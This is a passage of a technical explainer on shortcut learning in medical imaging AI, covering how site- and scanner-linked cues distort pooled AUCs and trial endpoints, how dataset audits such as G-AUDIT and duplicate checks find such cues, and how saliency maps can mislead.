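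| Cancer from | Non-cancer from | Share of pairs | AUC, original model | AUC, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | US | 77% | about 0.98 | about 0.93 |
| US | US | 13% | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| UK | UK | 9% | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| US | UK | 1% | about 0.61 | about 0.84 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.945 | 0.920 |

Balancing the training data improved the model within both countries but lowered its pooled score. A third model, trained only on screening examinations, improved further within each country, with an AUC of 0.882 in the United States and 0.919 in the United Kingdom, but its pooled AUC fell further, to 0.905. A developer who chose among the three models by pooled AUC would pick the one that did worst in each country. The size of the American improvement is uncertain because the data included only 102 American cancers, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and third models overlap.

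Splitting the results by hospital isn't always enough. At the American hospital, 0.9% of screening examinations and 10.2% of diagnostic examinations showed cancer. The balanced model had an AUC of 0.861 on screening examinations and 0.862 on diagnostic ones, but 0.903 on the two together. An ultrasound study could have the same problem if it pooled patients from an emergency department and an outpatient clinic.

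A cue's association with cancer can also differ between sites. In the American training data, cancer was about twice as common in images without view markers (2.6%) as in images with them (1.2%). In the British training data, it was slightly more common in images with markers (20.4% compared with 17.7%). The British markers would therefore have slightly misled a model that had learned the American pattern.

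A good AUC at every site doesn't rule out a shortcut. Suppose a model adds the same amount to every score from one scanner. That scanner's patients keep the same ranking, so their AUC doesn't change. But hospitals act on scores above a threshold, and more of these patients will now exceed it. Tsue and colleagues found that their third model generally gave higher scores to images from the newer of two scanner models, although pooling the scanners didn't inflate the AUC. At a fixed threshold, a hospital with the newer scanner could expect more false alarms.

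Tsue and colleagues suggest that trials relying on a pooled AUC should consider balancing the disease rate across sites. In their simulation, two datasets each had a true AUC of 0.7, but 20% of cases were positive in one and 80% in the other. When the model gave much higher scores to the dataset with more positive cases, the pooled AUC was 0.85. When disease rates were similar, a large difference in scores between the datasets made the pooled AUC too low. Balancing therefore prevents inflation but doesn't guarantee a correct AUC, so reporting each site separately is safer.

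All the test images in the mammography study came from the same two sources as the training images, so the separate scores may still reflect shortcuts that work within one source. The company Whiterabbit AI funded the study.

### When the model measures a trial's outcome

A clinical trial compares the average outcome of treated patients with that of a control group. The effect of a measurement error depends largely on whether the error is the same in both groups.

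Nab, Groenwold and colleagues showed this with blood tests in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (2019). They started with a real trial in which iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by an average of 6.9 grams per litre. For each of several types of error, they then simulated 50,000 smaller trials with 54 women in each group.

| Error in the measurement | Average estimated effect (g/L) | Trials that miss a real effect | Trials that find an effect when there is none |
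|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | about 20% | 5% |
| Random, in both groups | 6.9 | 38% | 5% |
| Random, plus readings 5% too high in both groups | 7.2 | 37% | 5% |
| Random, plus readings 5% too high in the treated group only | 13.3 | 0.1% | 48% |

Random errors are as likely to make a reading too high as too low, so they tend to cancel out when researchers average many patients. They make the estimate less precise, but a larger trial can compensate. If R is the reliability of the measurement (the share of the variation in readings that reflects real differences between patients), a trial that would need N patients with a perfect measurement needs N / R. With a reliability of 0.5, it needs twice as many.

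A 5% error distorts the estimated benefit far more when it affects only one group than when it affects both. The control group's haemoglobin averages about 120, so if only the treated group's readings are 5% too high, its average rises by about 6 even if the supplement does nothing. A larger trial makes this false benefit look more certain.

A shortcut can produce exactly this kind of error in ultrasound. Suppose a model reads ejection fraction d percentage points higher on scanner X than on scanner Y. If a share p₁ of the treated patients' scans and a share p₀ of the control patients' scans come from scanner X, the model adds a false treatment effect of

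d × (p₁ − p₀).

With d = 5, p₁ = 80% and p₀ = 40%, a useless drug appears to raise ejection fraction by 2 points.

Randomising individual patients within each hospital tends to give the treatment groups a similar mix of scanners at the start. Comparing new patients with past ones offers no such protection, and assigning a small number of whole hospitals to each treatment offers little. The mix can also diverge after randomisation. Patients who recover may walk to the imaging department and be scanned on a large console, while those still in bed get a handheld scan. A drug that gets people out of bed sooner would then change the mix of scanners, and part of that change would appear in the model's output as an effect on the heart.

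Replacing a scanner during follow-up can also make patients falsely appear to improve. If every patient is scanned first on Y and later on X, ejection fraction appears to rise by 5 points in both groups, though the difference between the groups is still correct. Scheduling one group's later visits sooner than the other's can make this difference wrong as well.

Measurement errors that change over time can make a study's results very unreliable. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* describes simulations of long-running lifestyle trials in which the error changed over time, differed between treatments, or both. Depending on the type of error, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 0.6% to 89.8% of the simulated trials, instead of the expected 95%. The errors were in people's reports of what they ate, so these figures don't show how large the problem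 would be in ultrasound.

A shortcut can distort the result even when both groups use the same scanners at the same times. For example, suppose a model averages the patient's true ejection fraction with the mean ejection fraction of that hospital's patients in the training data. If a drug raises ejection fraction by 6 points, the measured rise is only 3 points. This shortcut makes an effective drug look weaker, though it won't make an ineffective drug look effective.

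Researchers can try to correct a model's readings by having experts measure a sample of the scans. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, explains why the obvious version of this doesn't work. If researchers calculate one average correction from all the checked scans and apply it to everyone, it raises or lowers both groups equally and cancels out of the comparison. The remaining bias is

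(average error in the treated group) − (average error in the control group),

where each error is the model's reading minus the expert's. Checking more scans doesn't reduce this bias. The researchers would have to calculate a separate correction for each group. Nab and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about correcting a trial with data from other patients: if the error differs between treatments, those patients must include people on both.

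In heart ultrasound, human and AI measurements can differ enough to matter, although the evidence doesn't attribute the differences to shortcuts. In *Concordance of left ventricular volumes and function measurements*, a study of 109 examinations, the average ejection fraction was 57.6% when people measured it and 63.3% when an AI system did. A trial that used human readers at the start and AI at the end would record an average rise of nearly 6 points in patients whose hearts hadn't changed.

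A small average difference between automated and manual measurements doesn't show that an endpoint is valid. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes an automated system whose ejection fractions, in more than 14,000 examinations, averaged only 1.8 points below the manual ones. The limits of agreement, which normally contain about 95% of the individual differences, were ±14.9 points. A large trial can tolerate this scatter if it is random, but not if some of it depends on the scanner and the trial has an uneven mix of scanners. The overall average can't be used to tell which is the case.

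A scanner's effect is also hard to separate from a reader's. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* mainly compares AI readings of handheld scans with human readings of scans from full-size scanners, so a disagreement could come from either the scanner or the reader. Comparing the AI's readings of both scans of the same patient would isolate the scanner's effect.

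### AI measurements in recent trials

*AI-assisted longitudinal cardiac phenotyping identifies domain-specific remodeling patterns in Fabry cardiomyopathy* used Us2.ai software to measure hearts across repeated examinations, mainly to make the measurements more consistent, and reports that researchers have used the same software in randomised studies. Automation removes variation between human readers, but if the software's measurements depend on the scanner, it will repeat the same error every time.

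Randomisation within one hospital doesn't remove the risk that a result depends on a shortcut. The review *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* describes a blinded trial of 3,495 heart examinations that compared first estimates of ejection fraction by AI and by sonographers. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The comparison was fair at that hospital because examinations were randomly assigned to the AI or a sonographer for the first estimate. But any local cue that helped the AI would have helped it throughout the trial, so the result may not hold at a hospital without that cue.

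A study of X-rays provides direct evidence of how a poor model affects a trial's endpoint. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two trials of a drug for inflammation of the spine. Normally two people score the damage on each patient's X-rays, and a further reading settles large disagreements. The researchers, who work for the drug company Novartis, tested two ways of replacing some of this work with AI. In one, the AI replaced the second person and its score counted towards the result. In the other, the AI's score only determined whether a second person needed to read the images.

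In the first trial, both methods gave an average damage score close to the human result of about 10 when the model was properly trained. The researchers then replaced the model's output with random numbers. The average rose to 18.9 with the method that counted the AI's score but stayed close to the human result with the method that didn't, although people had to do as much reading as before.

The second trial was a more realistic test because its patients had much milder disease than those in the model's training data. In the original trial, the average starting score was 0.74 in the treated group and 0.84 in the control group. Counting the AI's score raised these averages to 1.18 and 1.31, and roughly tripled the spread of the treated patients' changes over two years. Using the AI only to call in a second reader gave averages of 0.73 and 0.77.

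Every method led to the same conclusion as the original trials, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because neither trial found a significant difference in the worsening of damage, and a very noisy measurement would usually find none either. A trial with a clear treatment effect would better test whether AI scoring preserves that effect.

Regulators have begun to accept AI-assisted endpoints, under conditions that limit some of these errors. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) covers AIM-NASH, a tool that scores liver biopsies, not ultrasound images. Trials of drugs for MASH, a fatty liver disease, may use it for primary or secondary outcomes. A pathologist must accept or reject each score, and the laboratory should scan the slides with one named scanner model. The opinion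 applies only to the current, locked version of the software, and a major change might require a new qualification. The FDA (2025) qualified the same tool in December, its first such decision for an AI tool, and also left pathologists responsible for the final reading.

The scanner condition would be harder to meet in ultrasound because a trial can't repeat last year's examination the way a laboratory can rescan a glass slide on the approved machine. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that assesses trial outcomes more generally. It warns that a model's performance may change over time or between settings when new data differ from the training data.

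The choice of reader can decide whether a trial succeeds. PathAI, which makes AIM-NASH, reports that a trial of a drug combination missed its main endpoint, an improvement in liver scarring, when pathologists scored the biopsies manually, but met it with AI-assisted scoring. The AI may have revealed a real benefit by reducing random error, but an error that differed between the treatment groups could produce the same reversal, as the 13.3 in the haemoglobin simulation shows. So the reversal alone is not evidence that the AI's scores are more accurate.

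### When a shortcut still predicts well

A shortcut can remain useful as long as its link with the disease lasts, for example while a hospital keeps its handheld device for its sickest patients. But the link has to exist within the hospital, and it didn't at either hospital in the invented example.

Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* describes a partly useful shortcut in cancer pathology, which uses microscope images. It reports on a University of Warwick study of more than 8,000 patient samples. A model meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene might instead detect another tumour feature that often accompanies them. Its predictions would be accurate when the two occurred together but unreliable otherwise. The researchers found that such models were substantially less accurate within groups of similar tumours. They still consider the models useful for research,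 for screening candidates in drug development and for deciding which patients need attention first.

By the same reasoning, a hospital could justify using an ultrasound model with a stable shortcut to decide which scans a doctor reads first, if it tests the model on its own patients and keeps checking it. Good average accuracy wouldn't justify using the model to rule out disease, because the errors would be concentrated among patients who don't fit the shortcut's pattern, such as a severely ill person who walks into the outpatient clinic and is scanned on the large console.

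It also would not show that the model adds anything to what the staff know. The person who chose the handheld device already knew that the patient was very ill. In the Warwick study, AI accuracy on some tasks was just over 80%, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess.

Trial endpoints are the least suitable use for a model that relies on a stable shortcut, because a treatment can change the disease without changing the shortcut. If a drug heals the lungs of patients in intensive care, they may still be scanned with a handheld device, and a model that uses the device type as a sign of severe illness will give them the same severity score as before.

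A strong link with patients' later health doesn't make a measurement valid. In *Association of echocardiographic findings with mortality*, AI measurements of the heart were more strongly associated with death within a year than human ones. The paper's explanation is that the AI analysis always included strain, a measure of how much the heart muscle deforms as it beats. The AI's ejection fractions were only moderately correlated with the human ones, and were higher overall. A trial that uses ejection fraction as its endpoint would need evidence that the AI measures it correctly, even if the full set of measurements predicts survival well.

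## What can be found in the dataset before a model is trained?

A model can learn a shortcut from a dataset only if a cue is both related to the label and detectable in the image. Suppose a clinic scans its cancer patients on one machine and everyone else on another. A network can use the machine as a clue only if the two machines produce distinguishable images. If both machines instead scanned the same mix of patients, recognising the machine wouldn't help the network predict cancer.

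A dataset audit is a search for attributes that meet both conditions. It requires the images, the labels and some record of how each image was made, but no trained model, so developers can do it before training and buyers can ask for the results.

### Comparing labels with scanners, operators and dates

The simplest audit is a set of tables that count the labels for each scanner, probe, preset, year and operator. In this invented example, a department has scanned 1,000 breast lesions on two machines.

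| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner X | 350 | 150 |
| Scanner Y | 150 | 350 |

A model that called every lesion on scanner X malignant and every lesion on scanner Y benign would be right 70% of the time. Mutual information is another way to measure this link between scanner and diagnosis. Half of the lesions are malignant, so the uncertainty about any one of them is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the scanner changes the odds to 70:30, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.88 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.12 bits.

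If a dataset comes from several hospitals, each hospital needs its own table, because a cue's link with disease can differ between sites, as it did for the view markers in mammography. It also helps to tabulate which labels exist. In the heart segmentation study by Islam and colleagues, a table of which structures were outlined in each dataset would have revealed the risk of shortcut learning before training.

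Public datasets often lack the records that such tables need. *On the public dissemination and open sourcing of ultrasound resources* (Alsharid, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 72 public ultrasound datasets and scored how completely their makers had documented them. The largest group, about 40%, fell into the fifth of seven tiers. The score gives the scanner and probe, the acquisition protocol and the number of operators half the weight of basic facts such as the anatomy and the number of images. Even a dataset with a high score may lack the scanner and settings for each image, which an audit needs, because the score rates the description of the dataset as a whole.

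Hospitals usually have details such as the scanner model, preset and operator in the header of each DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. Converting the files to an ordinary picture format tends to discard these details. According to *Image Translation of Breast Ultrasound to Pseudo Anatomical Display by CycleGAN*, the BUSI breast images are PNG files, all from one scanner model. The scanner model therefore can't be a shortcut within BUSI, but the preset or the operator could be, and a PNG file has no standard place to record either.

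### Scoring attributes with G-AUDIT

A table shows how strongly an attribute is related to the label, but not whether a network can detect the attribute in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, describes a method called G-AUDIT that scores both.

The first score, utility, is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for chance agreement, which depends on the number of categories. A utility of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means the attribute completely determines the label. Calculating it requires only the labels and the records, not a trained model.

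To compute the second score, detectability, the researchers train networks to predict the attribute from the image. They divide the dataset into several parts, train a network on all but one, and use it to predict the attribute for the images in the remaining part. They repeat this until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the attribute's true values.

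A network might predict the scanner indirectly, by recognising the disease, if patients with the disease were more often imaged on a particular scanner. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network for each label, for example one on malignant lesions and one on benign lesions. All of a network's images then have the same diagnosis, so it can't use the diagnosis to predict the scanner.

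They do this only when the disease affects what the data look like. When the label is a later outcome, such as death in intensive care, splitting by label can create an association that doesn't otherwise exist. For example, suppose severe injuries and a disease are unrelated but both can be fatal. Among patients who died, those without severe injuries are more likely to have had the disease, so the two appear linked.

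The researchers then rank the attributes, putting those that score high on both measures at the top. A clinician still has to judge the ranking, because a genuine sign of disease would also score high on both.

Drenkow and colleagues tried the method on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label. They left out images with missing records.

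| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top have no medical connection with cancer. Image height and width probably indicate the camera or the clinic. The researchers resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training, so the networks must have recognised the original dimensions from traces in the picture. Skin colour was moderately detectable, but it was unrelated to the label in this dataset, so it offered no shortcut.

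Ordinary accuracy scores would have given a different ranking. The network that predicted sex had an F1 score of 0.736, compared with 0.510 for the network that predicted image width. But guessing is right more often for sex, which has only two categories, than for width, which has many.

If half of the lesions were malignant, a yes-or-no mark with a utility of 0.05 would match the diagnosis about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To estimate how much harm such a weak link could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, easily visible mark to the images and varied how often it matched the diagnosis. They trained a model on each version and tested it twice, first with the mark as reliable as in training and then with the mark always pointing to the wrong diagnosis. At the utility of the three top attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test.

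The researchers describe this as an approximate upper bound. Few hospitals would have a perfectly reversed link between camera and cancer, and real attributes are harder to detect than the artificial mark. The estimate is also rough because the mark has two values and the year has many.

A high rank means that a shortcut is available, but a particular model may not use it. Drenkow and colleagues found that the year could be read almost perfectly from the internal features of a trained diagnosis network, but this doesn't show that the network used it. The method's forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), provides better evidence that the two scores predict actual bias. It planted artefacts in medical images and trained hundreds of models on them. The scores reliably identified the artefacts that biased the models, even nearly invisible ones.

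Drenkow and colleagues also applied G-AUDIT to hospital notes and intensive-care records, but not to ultrasound. The calculation does not depend on the type of data, so an ultrasound team with good records could use it. Both examples suggest attributes to include.

In the intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading. The ultrasound equivalent is whether the operator took a measurement. The hospital notes were used for three tasks in recognising stigmatising language, and in two of them the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But the specialties had very different patients. All those in obstetrics and gynaecology were women, and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black. In ultrasound, a high score for one clinic could likewise come from its patients, its equipment or both.

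### Training a model on the cue alone

G-AUDIT scores one attribute at a time, so it can miss attributes that predict the label only in combination. Researchers can detect these by training a cue-only model, which receives the suspected cues but not the anatomy, and measuring how well it predicts the diagnosis. Ultrasound allows at least three versions of this test.

In a background-only test, researchers black out the sector and train a network on what remains, including the text, icons and settings around the edge. The outline of the blacked-out area can still reveal the probe and the depth setting. Using one large mask for every image hides this outline, so comparing the results from the two kinds of mask indicates how much the outline contributes.

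In a marks-only test, the researchers copy the calipers and labels onto a blank image in their original positions. The result needs careful interpretation because calipers placed at the edges of a lesion also show its size, which may be real evidence about the disease. A second version removes the size information by giving the network only the number and type of marks.

A simple statistical model predicts the diagnosis from metadata alone, using the scanner, probe, preset, depth, year and operator. In the mammography data of Tsue and colleagues, country alone would have been a useful predictor.

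A cue-only result means little until it is compared with chance. For accuracy, chance is the share of the most common label, so a background-only model that is 90% accurate has learned nothing if 90% of the lesions are benign. For the AUC, chance is 0.5, but small test sets scatter widely around it. With n₁ diseased and n₀ healthy patients, the standard error of a useless model's AUC is about

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)].

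With 50 patients in each group, the standard error is 0.058, so a useless model would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests. An AUC of 0.58 on such a test set is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. The formula assumes one image per patient. If patients have several images each, it is safer to shuffle the diagnoses among the patients many times, repeat the training and testing each time, and see what range of scores results.

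The other comparison is with a full model, trained and tested on the same patients with the anatomy visible. Suppose the full model's AUC is 0.90. If the background-only model scores 0.88, a model that uses the anatomy and one that uses only the edge of the screen could score almost the same on this test set, so the 0.90 is weak evidence of medical skill. If the background-only model scores 0.70, it is half as far above chance (0.50) as the full model. This doesn't show that half of the full model's advantage over chance comes from the background, because the full model may ignore the background, or the background and the anatomy may provide the same information.

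A score near 0.5 rules out only the cues that were in the cue-only model's input. *Mask of Truth* describes a related experiment that masked different parts of chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. The AUCs gave strong evidence of shortcut learning in the X-rays but no sign of it in glaucoma detection from the eye photographs. *Mask of Truth* warns that a shortcut can be hard to detect when it lies in the same area as the disease. This is a serious limitation for ultrasound, because much of the acquisition signature is inside the sector, and blacking out the sector removes it along with the anatomy. A network trained on small patches of ordinary tissue, away from the lesion, would be a better test of these cues, provided the disease doesn't change that tissue too.

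### Testing labels that the anatomy should not predict

Another check is to keep the images but replace the label with a negative control, which is a label that should not be predictable from the anatomy. If a network predicts it anyway, the images must contain some other information associated with it.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the best-known example, in which Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project funded by the US National Institutes of Health. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate, but even that is too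 high for a label that has nothing to do with knees.

The three researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment and to the markers that clinics place on the image, and conclude that the result was neither luck nor a discovery about diet. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these cues had little success, because a network prevented from using one would learn another that it had previously ignored. Removing the top-ranked attribute from an ultrasound dataset may therefore only lead a model to use the next one, so the audit should be repeated after each change.

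Diet is an imperfect negative control because knees differ with age, sex and body weight, and so do eating and drinking habits, so some of the accuracy may have come from real anatomy. Researchers can avoid this problem by tossing a coin for each patient, labelling all of that patient's images with the result, and training a network to predict the label. A new patient's images contain no information about the toss, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 suggests that the network is recognising patients whose images it was trained on.

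### Repeated patients and duplicate images

Leakage occurs when images from the same patient appear in both the training and test data. Two frames from one examination share the same anatomy, settings and on-screen text, so a network trained on one can recognise the other without having learned anything about the disease. This inflates the model's accuracy and also distorts the audit. A background-only model may seem to link text to cancer when it has only memorised which patient had which background. The usual remedy is to put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

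Finding patients who appear in both the training and test sets requires reliable patient identifiers. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* compares the identifiers in four public breast datasets. One of them, BUS-UCLM, has 683 images but only 38 identifiers, an average of 18 images each. If a developer randomly puts 20% of the images in the test set, a patient with 18 images has about a 98% chance of appearing in both sets. The 683 images also provide much less variety than images from 683 different patients would.

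BUSI has the opposite problem. The benchmark lists 780 identifiers for its 780 images, but *Image Translation of Breast Ultrasound to Pseudo Anatomical Display by CycleGAN* reports 600 patients. If so, the identifiers label images, not patients, and splitting by identifier is no better than splitting at random. BUS-BRA, another of the four datasets, also has as many identifiers as lesion images (1,875), so anyone using it should check whether the identifiers refer to patients.

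BUSI also contains many duplicates. *Letter to the Editor* (Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek, 2023) warned that inconsistencies in the dataset could significantly affect studies based on it. By then, the BUSI paper had 298 citations.

Several teams have since published counts of the defects. *Deep Learning for Describing Breast Ultrasound Images with BI-RADS Terms* used SIFT, an algorithm that matches distinctive points in two images even if one is rotated or enlarged, and found that 150 of the 780 images had at least one nearly identical copy. Eight of these had a copy in a different class, including six that appeared as both benign and malignant. The team discarded 189 images. They also excluded separate images of the same nodule from different moments in a scan. SIFT did not catch these, so software that finds copies cannot replace patient identifiers. Duplicates were much rarer in the two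 other public datasets the team checked, with 2 among 163 images and 8 among 562.

*Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification* checked only BUSI's 647 lesion images. It removed 125 duplicates, 43 images of areas other than the breast, 17 with lesions of more than one class and 5 that showed a biopsy needle, which left 457. *Curated benchmark dataset for ultrasound based breast lesion analysis* reports significant defects in more than 40% of BUSI images, including measurement marks and the boxes that scanners draw for colour Doppler, a display of blood flow.

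The counts differ partly because the teams examined different subsets and looked for different defects. Some of the defects could also act as shortcuts. A needle in an image means that a doctor was worried enough to take a sample, and operators may be more likely to turn on Doppler for a suspicious lesion. A high score on BUSI is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer explains which images were removed and how the rest were split. The counts don't show how much duplicates or marks contributed to any published accuracy figure.

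### Attributes that nobody recorded

Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would automatically reveal shortcuts such as chest drains, which researchers had previously found by looking through images. It can do so only if the dataset records which patients had drains. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues studied that shortcut, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging had to label the drains in one of the datasets by hand. They worked separately and discarded any image on which they couldn't agree, until they had 300 X-rays that showed both a collapsed lung and a drain.

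A similar exercise should be feasible in ultrasound, because calipers and text are easier to recognise than drains. A person could go through a few hundred images and note the calipers, labels, body icons, Doppler boxes and needles in each, but would find only what they thought to look for. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe an alternative in which software groups similar images and a person then works out what each group has in common. This depends less on what the person already suspects, but it works only if the important groups differ in the features the software compares.

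An attribute also has to be recorded in a form that matches the task. In the thyroid study by Yao and colleagues, every training image had calipers. An auditor who recorded only whether calipers were present would have calculated a utility of zero, because an attribute that never varies can't predict anything. The useful cue was the calipers' position, so an audit would have had to compare their coordinates with the edges of the box around each nodule.

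## What do saliency maps and other explanation methods reveal, and when do they mislead?

Saliency maps can highlight a caliper or a line of text that a model may be using as a shortcut, but they can't show that the model depends on it, because they often highlight conspicuous marks whether or not the model uses them. They can also miss a cue spread over the whole image, such as the texture a scanner gives its images.

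A saliency map, or heat map, shows how much each part of an image contributed to a model's prediction, according to an explanation method. A dataset audit can't show which of the available shortcuts a particular model has learned, so saliency maps are widely used to try to find out.

### How three methods compute a map

Suppose a network gives a breast ultrasound image a score of 0.90 for "malignant". The image shows a dark lump with a caliper mark on each side. The lump and the caliper marks could each have contributed to the score.

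Grad-CAM divides the credit using the network's feature maps. A feature map is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a bright cross, appears at each place in the image. Bricout, Hardman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond segmentation accuracy*, used Grad-CAM on an ultrasound model and give the calculation in two steps. The first step finds the importance of each feature map:

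αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂Y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Y is the score, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The derivative is the rate at which the score rises as that value rises, so αₖ is the average sensitivity of the score to feature map k. The second step adds the feature maps together, weighted by importance:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the diagnosis.

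Suppose one feature map responds to crosses and has a value of 4 at the left caliper and 0 in the lump. Another responds to dark areas and has a value of 0 at the caliper and 3 in the lump. If their importances are 0.5 and 0.2, the caliper gets a credit of 2.0 and the lump gets 0.6.

Real Grad-CAM maps are often too coarse to separate a caliper from the edge of the lump it touches. In a common network such as ResNet50, the last feature maps for a 224 by 224 pixel image have only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. When the caliper and the edge fall in the same cell, a bright spot there could come from either.

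Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and works backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its credit among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ] Rₖ

R is a unit's credit, aⱼ is the output of unit j, and wⱼₖ is the strength of its connection to unit k in the next layer. If a unit with a credit of 0.8 received 3 from a unit that responds to crosses and 1 from a unit that responds to dark areas, it passes 0.6 back to the first and 0.2 to the second. The process ends at the pixels, so the map is much finer than Grad-CAM's. Variants include LRP-ε, which adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and LRP-αβ, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

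Occlusion requires no access to the network's internals. Software covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. If covering the left caliper lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.85 and covering the lump lowers it to 0.50, the lump gets eight times as much credit. But the right caliper was still visible in the first case and may have kept the score high, so the two calipers together could matter much more than this result suggests. The covering patch also makes the image unlike anything in the training data, which can change the score by itself.

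Credit therefore means something different in each method. In Grad-CAM it reflects how sensitive the score is to small changes, in LRP it is a share of the score, and in occlusion it is a measured change in the output. The methods can give different results for the same image without any of them being wrong.

### Turning maps into a measurement

Looking at a few maps is a poor test of a model, because someone has to choose them. It is better to calculate the same number for every image in the test set. One option is the share of credit that falls in a region:

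share = (credit inside the region) / (credit in the whole image)

The region might be the sector, an expert's outline of the anatomy, or the pixels that make up the calipers and text. Bransby and colleagues used this measure in their heart-view study, with the sector as the region.

The share of a saliency map's credit that falls in a region is hard to interpret without the region's size. If the sector fills 70% of the screen, a map with evenly spread credit would also put 70% of it there. In a small region, a low share can look harmless when it isn't. Calipers that cover 0.5% of the pixels and get 5% of the credit have ten times the average credit per pixel. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) allows for size by dividing the average credit per pixel in the region by the average over the whole image. A result of 1 means the region gets only as much credit as its size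 would suggest.

Some methods give negative credit to pixels that lower the score, and how these values are averaged also affects the result. Clark and colleagues drop the minus signs before averaging, whereas Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average first and then drop the sign. If half of a caliper's pixels have a credit of +2 and the other half −2, the first approach gives 2 and the second gives 0.

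An average over the test set can hide a rare cue. Suppose a biopsy needle appears in 5% of images and gets ten times the usual credit there, while the same area gets the usual credit in the rest. The average for that area is then only 1.45 times the usual credit. Developers should therefore report the distribution of values, broken down by diagnosis, scanner and site.

### Maps of a model that fails

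Bricout and colleagues tested whether the share of credit inside the correct outline was related to accuracy. They trained a network to outline fluid-filled pipes in a phantom, a block of artificial tissue that medical physicists scan to check equipment. The 162 images came from ten probes on three makes of scanner. The average Dice score was 0.81.

The researchers compared the share with the Dice score using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For Grad-CAM maps from the last part of the network, the correlation averaged 0.60 but varied widely between the five groups of test images. Some of this correlation may come from the method itself, because the researchers computed Grad-CAM for the pixels the network had outlined, so the credit would tend to fall on the correct pipe whenever the outline did.

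The network failed completely on seven images, outlining nothing in three and the wrong pipe in four. The areas Grad-CAM highlighted still included part of the correct pipe in one of the images with no outline and in an image the paper shows where the network outlined the wrong pipe. So a map can highlight the right structure even when the model's answer is wrong.

Other warning signs were no more useful. Two measures of the network's uncertainty correlated only weakly with accuracy. The researchers also tried four automatic checks for poor outlines, based on features such as the outline's area. Empty outlines were easy to catch, but each check flagged at least 99% of the non-empty ones.

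The study has considerable limits. It included no patients and tested only one network design. Every probe that produced test images had also produced training images, and two images of the same pipe from the same probe could be divided between the training and test sets. Bricout and colleagues chose their example maps after seeing the results, and they describe the maps as evidence of where the network is sensitive, not of what caused its output.

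### Finding patterns across many maps

Studying thousands of maps one by one is impractical. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in which software shrinks the LRP maps and groups similar ones, and a person then examines each group. They used it to show that a model recognised horses partly by a watermark that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the training data.

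Hinns and Martens point out that this kind of grouping depends mainly on position. A watermark that moves from corner to corner would produce several groups instead of one. In ultrasound, SpRAy should therefore be better at finding a manufacturer's logo, which stays in one place, than calipers, which move with the lesion.

Hinns and Martens instead group the credit by named parts of the image, such as "eyes" or "watermark". Software divides each image into these parts, averages the credit in each one, and ranks them. Averaging the results over many images gives a summary they call semi-global, because it covers more than one image but can still reveal a pattern that affects only some of them.

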